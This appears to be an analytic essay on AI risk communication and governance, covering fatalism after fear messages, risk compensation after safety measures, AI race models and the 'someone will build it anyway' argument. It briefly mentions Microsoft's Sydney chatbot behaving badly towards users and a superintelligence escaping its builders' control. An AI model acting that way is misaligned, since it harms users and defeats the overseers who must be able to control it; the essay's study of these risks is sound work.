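A fear message, as usually defined, warns people that they will be harmed unless they take a recommended action, so it implies that they can avoid the harm. A probability of AI catastrophe doesn't recommend an action, so the evidence that fear messages work offers only limited support for publishing that probability on its own.

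In March 2020, Hayes and Clerk showed two groups of Americans the same alarming paragraph about Covid-19, followed by different conclusions. One group read that the virus was unstoppable, and the other read that social distancing worked and would buy time for a vaccine. A third group read nothing. Compared with reading nothing, the first message made people slightly more fatalistic and the second made them slightly less so. The hopeful message also increased stated support for measures against the virus by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while the fatalistic message had no measurable effect on that support.

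### Which conditions carry over to AI

Kerwin expects rational fatalism to arise for conditions that people see as all-or-nothing, incurable and impossible to detect immediately. Human extinction is all-or-nothing and permanent. People would notice it, but they might not notice losing their last chance to prevent it. A laboratory head who thinks that chance has already gone is in much the same position as a villager who thinks they already have HIV. A developer may also expect several others to take the same risk, which is similar to a villager expecting unavoidable future exposures to HIV.

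The total risk at Kerwin's turning point is 63%, far above the medians published by forecasters and researchers, which range from 0.38% to 12.3%. In his model, raising the estimate from 1% to 10% strengthens the case for care. A minister who becomes fatalistic after such an increase must therefore have changed some other belief too.

The minister might have concluded that nearly all of the extra danger lies beyond the country's control. Suppose the country's own laboratories add a 1% risk, and the estimated risk from all other sources rises from 1% to 10%. By Akesson and colleagues' formula, eliminating the domestic risk now lowers the total by 0.90 percentage points, down from 0.99. That weakens the case for action by only about a tenth, which is hardly a reason to give up. A minister who does give up probably also doubts that the proposed measure would work, or thinks it was barely worth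 taking before.

Small risks can reach the turning point if they continue long enough. If AI carried a 1% risk of extinction every year for a century, the cumulative risk would be about 63%. A one-year halt that removed all of that year's risk would raise the chance of surviving the century by 0.37 percentage points. If the yearly risk were 3%, the same halt would raise it by only 0.15 points, because humanity would probably die out in some other year.

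A lasting measure would be worth far more. If the yearly risk started at 1%, halving it in every year would raise the chance of surviving the century by 24 points; if it started at 3%, the gain would be 17 points. People fatalistic about a short pause could therefore have a strong reason to support permanent safeguards. Governments and laboratories may be able to make each year of AI development safer, whereas villagers in Malawi could not change how easily HIV spreads.

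This calculation assumes that the danger stays constant and that each year's risk is independent of the others. If most of the danger comes from a single period, such as the first months after someone builds a superintelligent system, a short delay that makes this period safer could be worth much more. Successive AI systems may also share the same flaw or protection, in which case surviving the first would be good evidence that the next is safe. The total risk would then grow more slowly than Kerwin's formula implies.

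The participants in these experiments were also very different from the people who run AI companies. They were villagers and internet users deciding about sex, handwashing or a short video, and much of what they did affected their own health. A government can change what millions of people do and ask other governments to do the same, so fatalism should be less reasonable for its leaders. An ordinary citizen who hears an AI estimate has less control over the danger than a villager has over catching HIV, so trials of messages about climate change are a closer comparison for citizens.

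### Signs of fatalism in an audience

Inaction alone is a poor sign of fatalism because, as Ferrara and colleagues point out, people who do nothing after a warning include both those who never felt threatened and those who felt so threatened that they avoided the subject. An adviser should therefore ask people how large they think the risk is and, separately, what they think they could do about it.

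Some gloomy remarks can be better signs of fatalism than others. On Hayes and Clerk's scale, people who wondered why they should bother, or saw no point in trying, tended to be fatalistic in their other answers too. Agreeing that the virus was under the control of forces one could not influence was a much weaker sign. The average answer to that statement was 4.1 on the seven-point scale, although the average fatalism score was only 2.6. By analogy, a minister who says that other countries will largely decide the future of AI may simply be realistic, but one who asks why anyone should bother testing models is more worrying.

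Calm can also be a warning sign. Hayes and Clerk found that more fatalistic people reported less fear and insecurity but more depression. They suggest that giving up the struggle to control a threat can reduce anxiety, although a correlation can't show which came first. If people who were worried about AI seem relieved after hearing a higher estimate, the adviser should check whether they have decided that nothing can be done.

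Fatalistic people may also lose interest in finding out more. In Malawi, among people who had not heard the correct risk figure, those with the highest estimates of the risk were about 8 percentage points less likely than the rest to report a recent HIV test. Hearing the correct figure raised the share of people with the highest estimates who reported a test by about 25 points. People in the district greatly overreport testing, so the true effect may be smaller. A laboratory head who cancels a safety test because no result would change the plan may be fatalistic in the same way.

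Someone who refuses to read the evidence, or accuses the adviser of scaremongering, may be managing fear in the way Witte describes. Repeating the estimate more forcefully will probably make this worse. The adviser could first ask which measures the person thinks would work and what would make them hard to adopt.

The most direct test is to ask what the person would do if the risk were much lower. Someone who thinks the risk is 80% but would do more at 20% has passed the turning point in Kerwin's model, and a higher estimate is likely to make them less careful. If the person does nothing because the danger seems small, a lower risk would give them even less reason to act.

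## Allowing for extra risk taken when people feel safer

A new safeguard can lead people to take more risk, which is called risk compensation, as the lower estimate did for the average participant in the Malawi trial. Someone who reassures a minister about AI or makes AI models safer needs to know how much of the benefit will be lost because people take more risk in response. Researchers have argued about the size of this effect for fifty years, mostly in studies of car safety.

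### Safer cars and riskier drivers

In the 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other protections (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that these rules made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. The protections didn't help pedestrians, and Peltzman concluded that extra deaths outside cars cancelled out the lives saved inside them. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), he said he was most confident that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate".

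Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, points out that Peltzman worked from national trends in deaths and economic conditions, so his estimate of the rules' effect depends on a guess about how many people would have died without them. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and adjusted for the type and age of each vehicle. Cars that met the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

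Seat-belt laws allow a closer check. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, describes how people respond to a safety measure with a number f:

actual improvement = (1 + f) × expected improvement.

The expected improvement is what engineers would predict if nobody changed their behaviour. If they predict 10% fewer deaths and f is −0.4, deaths fall by 6%. If f is −1, riskier behaviour cancels the whole benefit, and if f is below −1, the measure does harm. Evans compared the fall in deaths after seat-belt laws with the fall expected from how well belts work and how many more people wore them. He estimated that f was between −0.1 and 0.2, so the laws delivered at least 90% of the expected benefit. On a test track, drivers did not change their speed in any consistent way when they started or stopped wearing a belt.

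### Whether people restore a fixed level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman's, called risk homeostasis. In *Safety Incentive Programmes* (2011) and a companion article, he argues that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they reach it. He imagines a new cigarette that is half as deadly as existing ones. If health concerns were all that had limited their smoking, smokers would smoke twice as many and face the same risk as before.

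On this view, giving people more reason to avoid accidents can lower the accident rate for long periods, while safer equipment cannot. Wilde cites a German company scheme that paid professional drivers 350 marks for each half-year without an at-fault accident. In the scheme's first year, direct accident costs fell to less than a third of their earlier level and stayed there for over three decades.

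The scheme shows that incentives can work, but not that equipment fails. The evidence on seat-belt laws is a serious problem for the theory, which requires f to be about −1. A defender could reply that the laws also lowered the level of risk drivers were willing to accept. But unless someone measures that level separately, the theory can explain any result. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams flatly reject Wilde's claim that road safety research had validated the theory. Some evidence does favour Wilde. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes and colleagues report a simulation in which certain driving behaviours more than made up for a change in risk.

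The best-known test of Wilde's theory took place in Munich. Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, which generally shortens stopping distance and helps the driver keep control. An analysis of German crash records predicted that the brakes would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how the Munich researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without these brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment matters because riskier drivers may choose to buy cars with better brakes.

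According to Evans, drivers with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no change in the total number. Drivers probably offset only part of the brakes' benefit, because the additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented. Total harm therefore probably fell, but by less than engineers had expected. The researchers also identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

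Evans reviews other cases with very different results:

| Safety change | What happened | Expected benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt laws | No clear change in driving | Little or none |
| Studded tyres in Sweden | Drivers took a curve faster but were still less likely to skid | Part |
| Faster acceleration, on a private road | Drivers used 0.37 of the extra 0.50 seconds to pull out in front of closer cars | About three-quarters |
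| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | As many crashes, but less severe ones | Part |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | Cars hit about twice as many people, relative to the number crossing | More than all |

### How much extra use cancels a safeguard

Wilde's cigarette is an example of a general rule. If a safeguard cuts the risk of each use by a fraction r, and use grows by a factor m, the total risk is m × (1 − r) times its earlier level. The extra use exactly cancels the safeguard when

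m = 1/(1 − r).

A safeguard that cuts the risk of each use by 60% therefore stops reducing total risk once use grows by a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5. If use doubles, total risk is still 20% lower than before the safeguard, but if use triples, it is 20% higher. A weak safeguard is much easier to cancel. If r is 10%, use has to grow by only about 11%. The rule assumes that each use is otherwise as dangerous as before. If people also use the technology in riskier ways, a smaller increase in use is enough to cancel the safeguard.

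A reassuring estimate does not make anything safer, so r is zero, the break-even factor is 1, and any extra use adds to the total risk. The Malawi trial did not make HIV less infectious, so no gain in safety offset the average rise in sexual activity. Correcting people's beliefs could still have made them better off, because they had been giving up something they valued to avoid a danger they overestimated.

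### Evidence from HIV prevention

Circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV from a woman, and health officials worried that circumcised men would stop using condoms. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision*, a review, cites a pooled analysis of randomised trials and cohort studies that found no extra risk-taking for at least two years. Of the more recent studies it cites, five found no evidence of extra risk-taking, four found possible signs of it, and one found that men had more partners but also used condoms more.

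These results may be better than a typical programme would achieve. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* notes that men in the trials received intensive health education, which could have kept them careful. It also reports that, in mathematical models, risk compensation does little damage if only circumcised men and their partners take more risk, but much more if the whole population does, because uncircumcised men then take extra risks without the protection of circumcision.

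Compensation can also expose people to dangers that the safeguard does not cover. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) notes that a growing number of studies of HIV-prevention drugs describe a rise in other sexually transmitted infections. The drugs do not prevent those infections, which could therefore become more common even while HIV becomes rarer. The researchers still want to move away from the focus on compensation, partly because they think judgements about other people's sex lives have shaped it.

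A protective measure may keep most of its benefit even if people respond by taking much more risk. In the worst case modeled in *The Potential Impact of Preventive HIV Vaccines in China*, extra risk-taking lowered the share of infections that vaccination prevented over ten years from 23% to 18%.

Partial compensation is common, and the response is close to zero in some of the best-studied cases, including seat-belt laws and the circumcision trials. Compensation that cancels the whole benefit seems to be rarer, though these cases can't give a percentage because researchers did not choose the safeguards at random. Complete compensation is most likely when people notice the safeguard, gain something by taking more risk, and overestimate their protection. Few drivers know about the beams inside their car doors, so few could drive faster because of them. An AI company knows about its own safeguards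 and can earn money by releasing a model sooner, so it is more like the Munich taxi drivers.

### What safer techniques do to the pace of AI

Competition could make AI companies more likely than drivers to take extra risks in response to safety improvements. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal model in which companies can build more capable systems by accepting more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how a safety breakthrough can leave the danger unchanged in this model, even if every company adopts it.

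Suppose a company can build a system at one of three levels of capability, which carry a 2%, 4% and 8% chance of disaster. Competition pushes it to accept a 4% risk, so it builds the middle one. A new technique then halves the risk at every level. The company moves up to the most capable system, and the chance of disaster stays at 4%. But if the middle system had been the most capable one possible, the company would have stayed there and the risk would have fallen to 2%.

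Safety improvements may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because these companies are already building the most capable systems they can. Somewhat careful companies have been holding back, and a small safety improvement can encourage them to build more capable systems. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety breakthrough could raise the total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice.

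A government might respond by helping the most careful company. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a related model to study subsidies for computing power. In the model, subsidising a developer usually makes everyone safer if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals think it is, but often makes everyone less safe if the developer thinks it is only somewhat harder.

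*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each speed up or pause. Both race when the risk of disaster is low enough and hold back when it is high enough. A reassuring report that both companies believed could therefore turn restraint into a race. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint more likely, because companies that keep pace with it can advance more quickly without taking any risk. The earlier result about breakthroughs is different because in that model more capability always means more risk, whereas here a company can stay at the safe limit as that limit rises.

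A safeguard could also do harm without anyone choosing to take more risk. *AI Safety* (2024) compares AI development to a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk on her hands lets her climb higher first, which makes the fall worse. Similarly, if an AI system is sure to fail eventually, and failure is worse the more powerful the system is, a measure that only postpones failure is harmful. The argument depends on failure being certain. The safeguard may be well worth having if researchers can use the extra time to prevent the failure, or if people decide in that time to stop making AI more powerful.

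### The dispute over training on human feedback

Some techniques make AI both safer and more useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that reason in written steps, which improves their performance and makes them easier to oversee. Such a technique can lead to an earlier release even if the company's attitude to risk stays the same.

The longest argument about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI as a step towards solving harder safety problems. In late 2022 OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, whose success set off a commercial race. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work against critics who say it did more harm than good.

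A critic commenting on the post estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed most of it to RLHF. Christiano replied that ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were, which they would soon have discovered anyway.

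Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the extra $10 billion 2% to 5% of the total, and Christiano accepted that this was plausible. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Both estimates are personal judgements, and they cover the whole product, so the effect of RLHF alone would be smaller.

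Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was later some evidence for the critic's view. It behaved so badly towards users that the critic considered it commercially unviable, and an outsider guessed that it had been given ordinary training instead of RLHF. If the guess was right, RLHF may have mattered because it stopped models from embarrassing their makers, which tests of average performance would miss.

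*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* argues that RLHF has done more to advance AI capabilities than to make AI safe. That could be true even if most of the advance would have happened without it. Nobody can observe how quickly companies would have released chatbots without RLHF, or how safe those chatbots would have been. A technique developed for safety did become part of a very successful product, but the claim that it sped up the whole field is still an inference, as is the claim that a reassuring safety report would make companies release models faster.

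### Signs of compensation after a reassuring report

A reviewer could test that second claim by recording what companies do before and after a favourable report or a new safeguard. Useful things to watch include:

- **Deployment speed.** Compare the time from the report to release with the company's earlier releases and with rivals that received no such report.
- **Testing and monitoring.** Check whether the company shortens its tests, drops a safeguard or moves safety staff to other work.
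- **Riskier uses.** Look for a more capable next model, or for permission to act with less supervision.
- **Behaviour elsewhere.** Find out whether other laboratories or governments relax too, even though the safeguard does not protect their systems.
- **Severity of accidents.** Record how bad incidents are as well as how many occur, since the number alone would have been misleading in Munich.
- **Dangers outside the report.** Ask whether staff treat a good result on biological weapons, for example, as evidence that they can also control the model.

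A company may release a model soon after it passes a test for reasons other than risk compensation. It may have been waiting only for the result, if the test was meant to decide whether to release the model. It may also be reacting to a competitor. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race.

To apply the break-even rule, the reviewer would also need to estimate how much the safeguard lowers the risk and decide what counts as use. Gan separates the danger of having a model in the world, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a more capable one. Keeping the model in service much longer could cancel the benefit of a safeguard against the first danger, and training new models more often could cancel the benefit of a safeguard against the second.

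## Answering the claim that someone will build it anyway

The head of a laboratory can believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and still keep building it. The usual justification is the replacement argument, that someone else would build it anyway. People who make this argument are often fatalistic only about stopping, and may be hopeful about building AI because they expect to do it more safely than whoever would replace them.

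The argument needs four premises:

1. If we stop, someone else will build the same technology.
2. They will build it about as soon as we would have.
3. They will be no more careful than we are.
4. Our stopping will not lead anyone else to stop or slow down.

If all four are true, a developer who stops loses money and influence without making anyone safer.

### Whether a replacement would be as fast and as dangerous

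Many groups would like to build very capable AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer have the means to build it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that only wealthy states with control of AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could attempt the first superintelligence project.

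A rival that could build the technology might choose not to use it. In the strategic model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind and only moderately hostile to the leader does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. This gives some reassurance to a leader considering a pause, but a long pause could let the rival catch up.

Even if someone else is certain to build the same system, they may build it later, and that delay can lower the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability before more capable ones appear. The delay may be short, since Christiano and his critic put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at between one and sixteen weeks.

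Whether the replacement would be more dangerous depends on what counts as a danger. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, whether or not China can control it, so it compares 10% with 20% and goes ahead.

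For humanity as a whole, though, the comparison favors American restraint. If China were also 10% likely to lose control, restraint would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%. Restraint would become as dangerous as going ahead only if China's chance of losing control reached 50%. If the United States raised its estimate of its own chance of losing control to 25%, it would prefer to hold back even for purely selfish reasons.

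Some evidence suggests that one developer's choices influence another's. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants based their decisions partly on their opponent's earlier choices. But participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, so a laboratory that paused alone might be tempted to neglect safety when it resumed work.

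Philosophers have also asked whether "it makes no difference" would be an excuse even if it were true. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagines 100 bandits who each take one bean from the lunch of each of 100 villagers. No villager notices the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take everything. The example is a good answer to developers who say their contribution is too small to matter. It is a weaker answer to a developer who is certain to be replaced, because the same harm would then happen whether or not that developer took part.

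### What one developer's decision is worth

In practice nobody can be certain of being replaced. As an invented illustration, suppose that five developers each carry an independent risk x of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − (1 − x)^5. If one developer abstains and nobody takes its place, the total falls by

x × (1 − x)^4,

the same formula that gave the benefit of avoiding a fifth exposure to HIV.

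| Risk from each developer | Total risk if all five build | Fall if one stops (percentage points) | Fall if all stop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 4.1 | 23 |
| 20% | 67% | 8.2 | 67 |
| 50% | 97% | 3.1 | 97 |

As the estimate of each developer's risk rises, stopping alone eventually lowers the total risk by less, while stopping together lowers it by more. If each developer's risk is 5%, stopping together lowers the total between five and six times as much as stopping alone. At 50%, it lowers the total 31 times as much. A higher estimate can therefore weaken the case for stopping alone while strengthening the case for an agreement.

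Stopping can also reduce the risk substantially when replacement is probable but not certain. Suppose each developer's risk is 5%, and there is an 80% chance that an equally dangerous newcomer would replace a developer that stops. Stopping would still lower the total risk by an average of 0.8 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is equivalent to saving more than 60 million lives.

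The developers' risks may not be independent. If they all rely on the same flawed technique, one developer's abstention would achieve very little, because any of the others could cause the same catastrophe. If all of them stopped, that would still remove the whole risk.

### Why teams race even when they know the danger

Competition can also affect how careful each developer is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

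A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

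- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous in the races that it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(e × n). If μ/(e × n) is greater than 1, the teams take every precaution.

With five teams, maximum enmity and a μ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. The risk is 50% with four teams, 33% with three and zero with two. The first premise of the replacement argument is true in this model, since someone builds the AI in every case. The argument still fails, because when a team drops out, the remaining teams have less reason to skimp on safety and the risk falls.

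Learning more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With μ still set to 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, maximum enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two, half the maximum enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five, maximum enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team knows every team's capability, the leader only needs enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up. It chooses a safety level equal to its capability lead divided by the enmity between teams. At the maximum enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 results in a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% risk of disaster. A team that knew none of the capabilities would have to allow for the many possible races in which cutting corners would not affect who won.

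A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. So private knowledge is usually safer than public knowledge, although public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill.

None of this information is about how dangerous the AI is. Each team already knows the exact probability that its own system will cause a disaster, and two bitter rivals still accept an average risk of 42%. They would accept less risk if they cared less about who won, or if they merged.

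### When it helps to know how far rivals have got

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model of two states, a number called decisiveness determines how much a lead improves the chance of winning. If the states are equally capable but one drops half of its precautions, that state wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 95% when decisiveness is 6.

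Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the plotted case. States take fewer safety precautions when they learn that their capabilities are close, and more when they learn that they are far apart. The second effect is larger when luck matters more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster, as a second-placed AI system might. States then take weaker precautions. If they know nothing about their capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, the safety level can fall by half when the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. Each state's precautions still slow it down just as much, but they provide only half of the protection.

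Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also start a race. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about production. The United States built missiles rapidly, and when it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would have been reassuring in this case, but it can also speed up a race. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed that the two countries were in a close race and led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite project that he had not treated as urgent.

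Knowing about rivals is more useful when developers can respond to one another. In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company can threaten to race if the other does. The longer a company can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to keep both companies slow. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are stable, so a company that expects its rival to race may help cause one.

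An inspector who confirms that a rival has stopped helps both sides. But publishing exactly how close two hostile developers are may make them less careful if neither has agreed to slow down.

### The atomic bomb after Germany gave up

Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. One of them, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, wanted the Allies to have a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that by the end of 1944 it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their project. He asked to leave Los Alamos and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

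Rotblat later said that other scientists with similar motives had stayed most often because they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no such scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

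*Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes a note by General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. In March 1945, Groves and the Under Secretary of War agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not "the necessity for going ahead". Groves had just warned that backing away from using the bomb would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. The physicist Richard Feynman later admitted that, in the rush to finish, he forgot to think about why he had joined.

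These scientists' original fear may have been sincere, but the project continued after the fear was gone. Someone who justifies building AI by pointing to a rival should therefore say in advance what they would do if the rival dropped out.

Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, so defenders of the replacement argument could reasonably cite it. But the head of intelligence at Los Alamos had insisted that Rotblat keep his reason secret, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues could hardly follow his example without knowing why he left. A laboratory head who stops publicly and explains why has a much better chance of influencing others.

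### The reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave for building AI

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk to propose a new AI project. In the email, which Tom's Hardware quotes in *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, Altman said that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI launched that December.

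Musk soon used a probability to argue for moving faster. In February 2016 he told his colleagues that Google's DeepMind would probably have more than a 10% chance of creating a "deep mind" within two or three years. He concluded that OpenAI should redouble its efforts to recruit the best people, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. The missile race shows why that rule can be harmful. His estimate made him hurry because it was about a rival's chance of success. An estimate of the danger from OpenAI's own work might have made him more careful.

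Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic calls its strategy a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers among the leaders. Musk later gave a similar reason for starting xAI. Each founder may have been right that others would build powerful AI without them, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI added three competitors to the race, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding competitors increases the danger.

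Anthropic's bet could still succeed. Suppose four developers each carry a 20% risk, and a careful fifth joins them with a risk of 2%. The newcomer adds about 0.8 percentage points to the total. It would offset this if its research or example cut each of the others' risk to about 19.6%. It would do further harm if the extra competition made the others less careful. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the company has to judge its own influence, and is likely to do so in its own favour.

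In February 2026 Anthropic built the replacement argument into its safety policy. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The change is reasonable if a pause by one of several equal competitors would achieve nothing. But if every leading company followed the same rule, none of them would pause in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect the leader to take the greatest risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative strategy, the leader also pauses and waits for its rival, but companies that are level pause together, as long as they have not gone too far beyond what safety research can handle. A company could add this to its policy by promising to pause whenever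 its closest competitors do. Its head would then have a practical reason to call for a shared slowdown, as Anthropic's head did in September 2026.

### Races that nobody should want to win

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions from them:

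- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.
- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat the world's armies could also destroy the state that built it. It would gain a decisive lead only if it improved very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
- **Loss of democracy.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

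Katzke and Futerman think such a race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Many people instead think of such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

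Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 10q on average, while racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is more than 1/9, so even a suspicious state should do it. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each state instead of 10, q would have to be more than 1/2.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends on what leaders believe about the danger. A leader who thinks superintelligence is easy to control and wants to dominate other states does face a prisoner's dilemma. Persuading both sides that the danger is high could turn their situation into a trust dilemma. If an adviser persuades only one side, that side may hold back while the other races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on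 superintelligence.

Each side would still need to check that the other was complying. Inspections often fail because they reveal too much about a state's other weapons. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to prevent arms control for AI in general, since military and civilian systems look alike and are used everywhere. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres and could keep them separate from military computers. They acknowledge that inspections would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

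### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people have often slowed or avoided technologies, including human cloning and nuclear power, that offered real benefits. The claim that someone will build it anyway has therefore often been false, at least for decades at a time.

Nuclear weapons provide some of the closest comparisons. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build them but have been unwilling to risk a race. South Africa secretly built six, then dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up such weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* proposes a similar bargain for other dangerous technologies, in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries and the state that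 is behind agrees not to pursue the most dangerous work.

Restraint can also fail in secret. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme in closed cities left off most maps, and anthrax from one of its laboratories killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. Advanced AI may be harder to hold back than any of these technologies, because companies can sell it long before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. The past cases show that someone else will not inevitably build what one developer gives up, but they are poor evidence of how likely someone is to do so with AI.

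Developers may also have other reasons for building AI. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, lists wealth, glory and reluctance to abandon a project after spending money on it. It also quotes the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who thinks the strongest motive is fear of missing out. A developer with these motives would want to continue even if every rival stopped.

An adviser can test whether a developer is building only because others would do it anyway by asking it to promise to stop if its main rivals also stop and inspectors can confirm it. A developer with that motive should be willing to agree, since the promise requires nothing of it unless the rivals stop. If several developers make the same promise, each can use the excuse only while the others refuse to stop.

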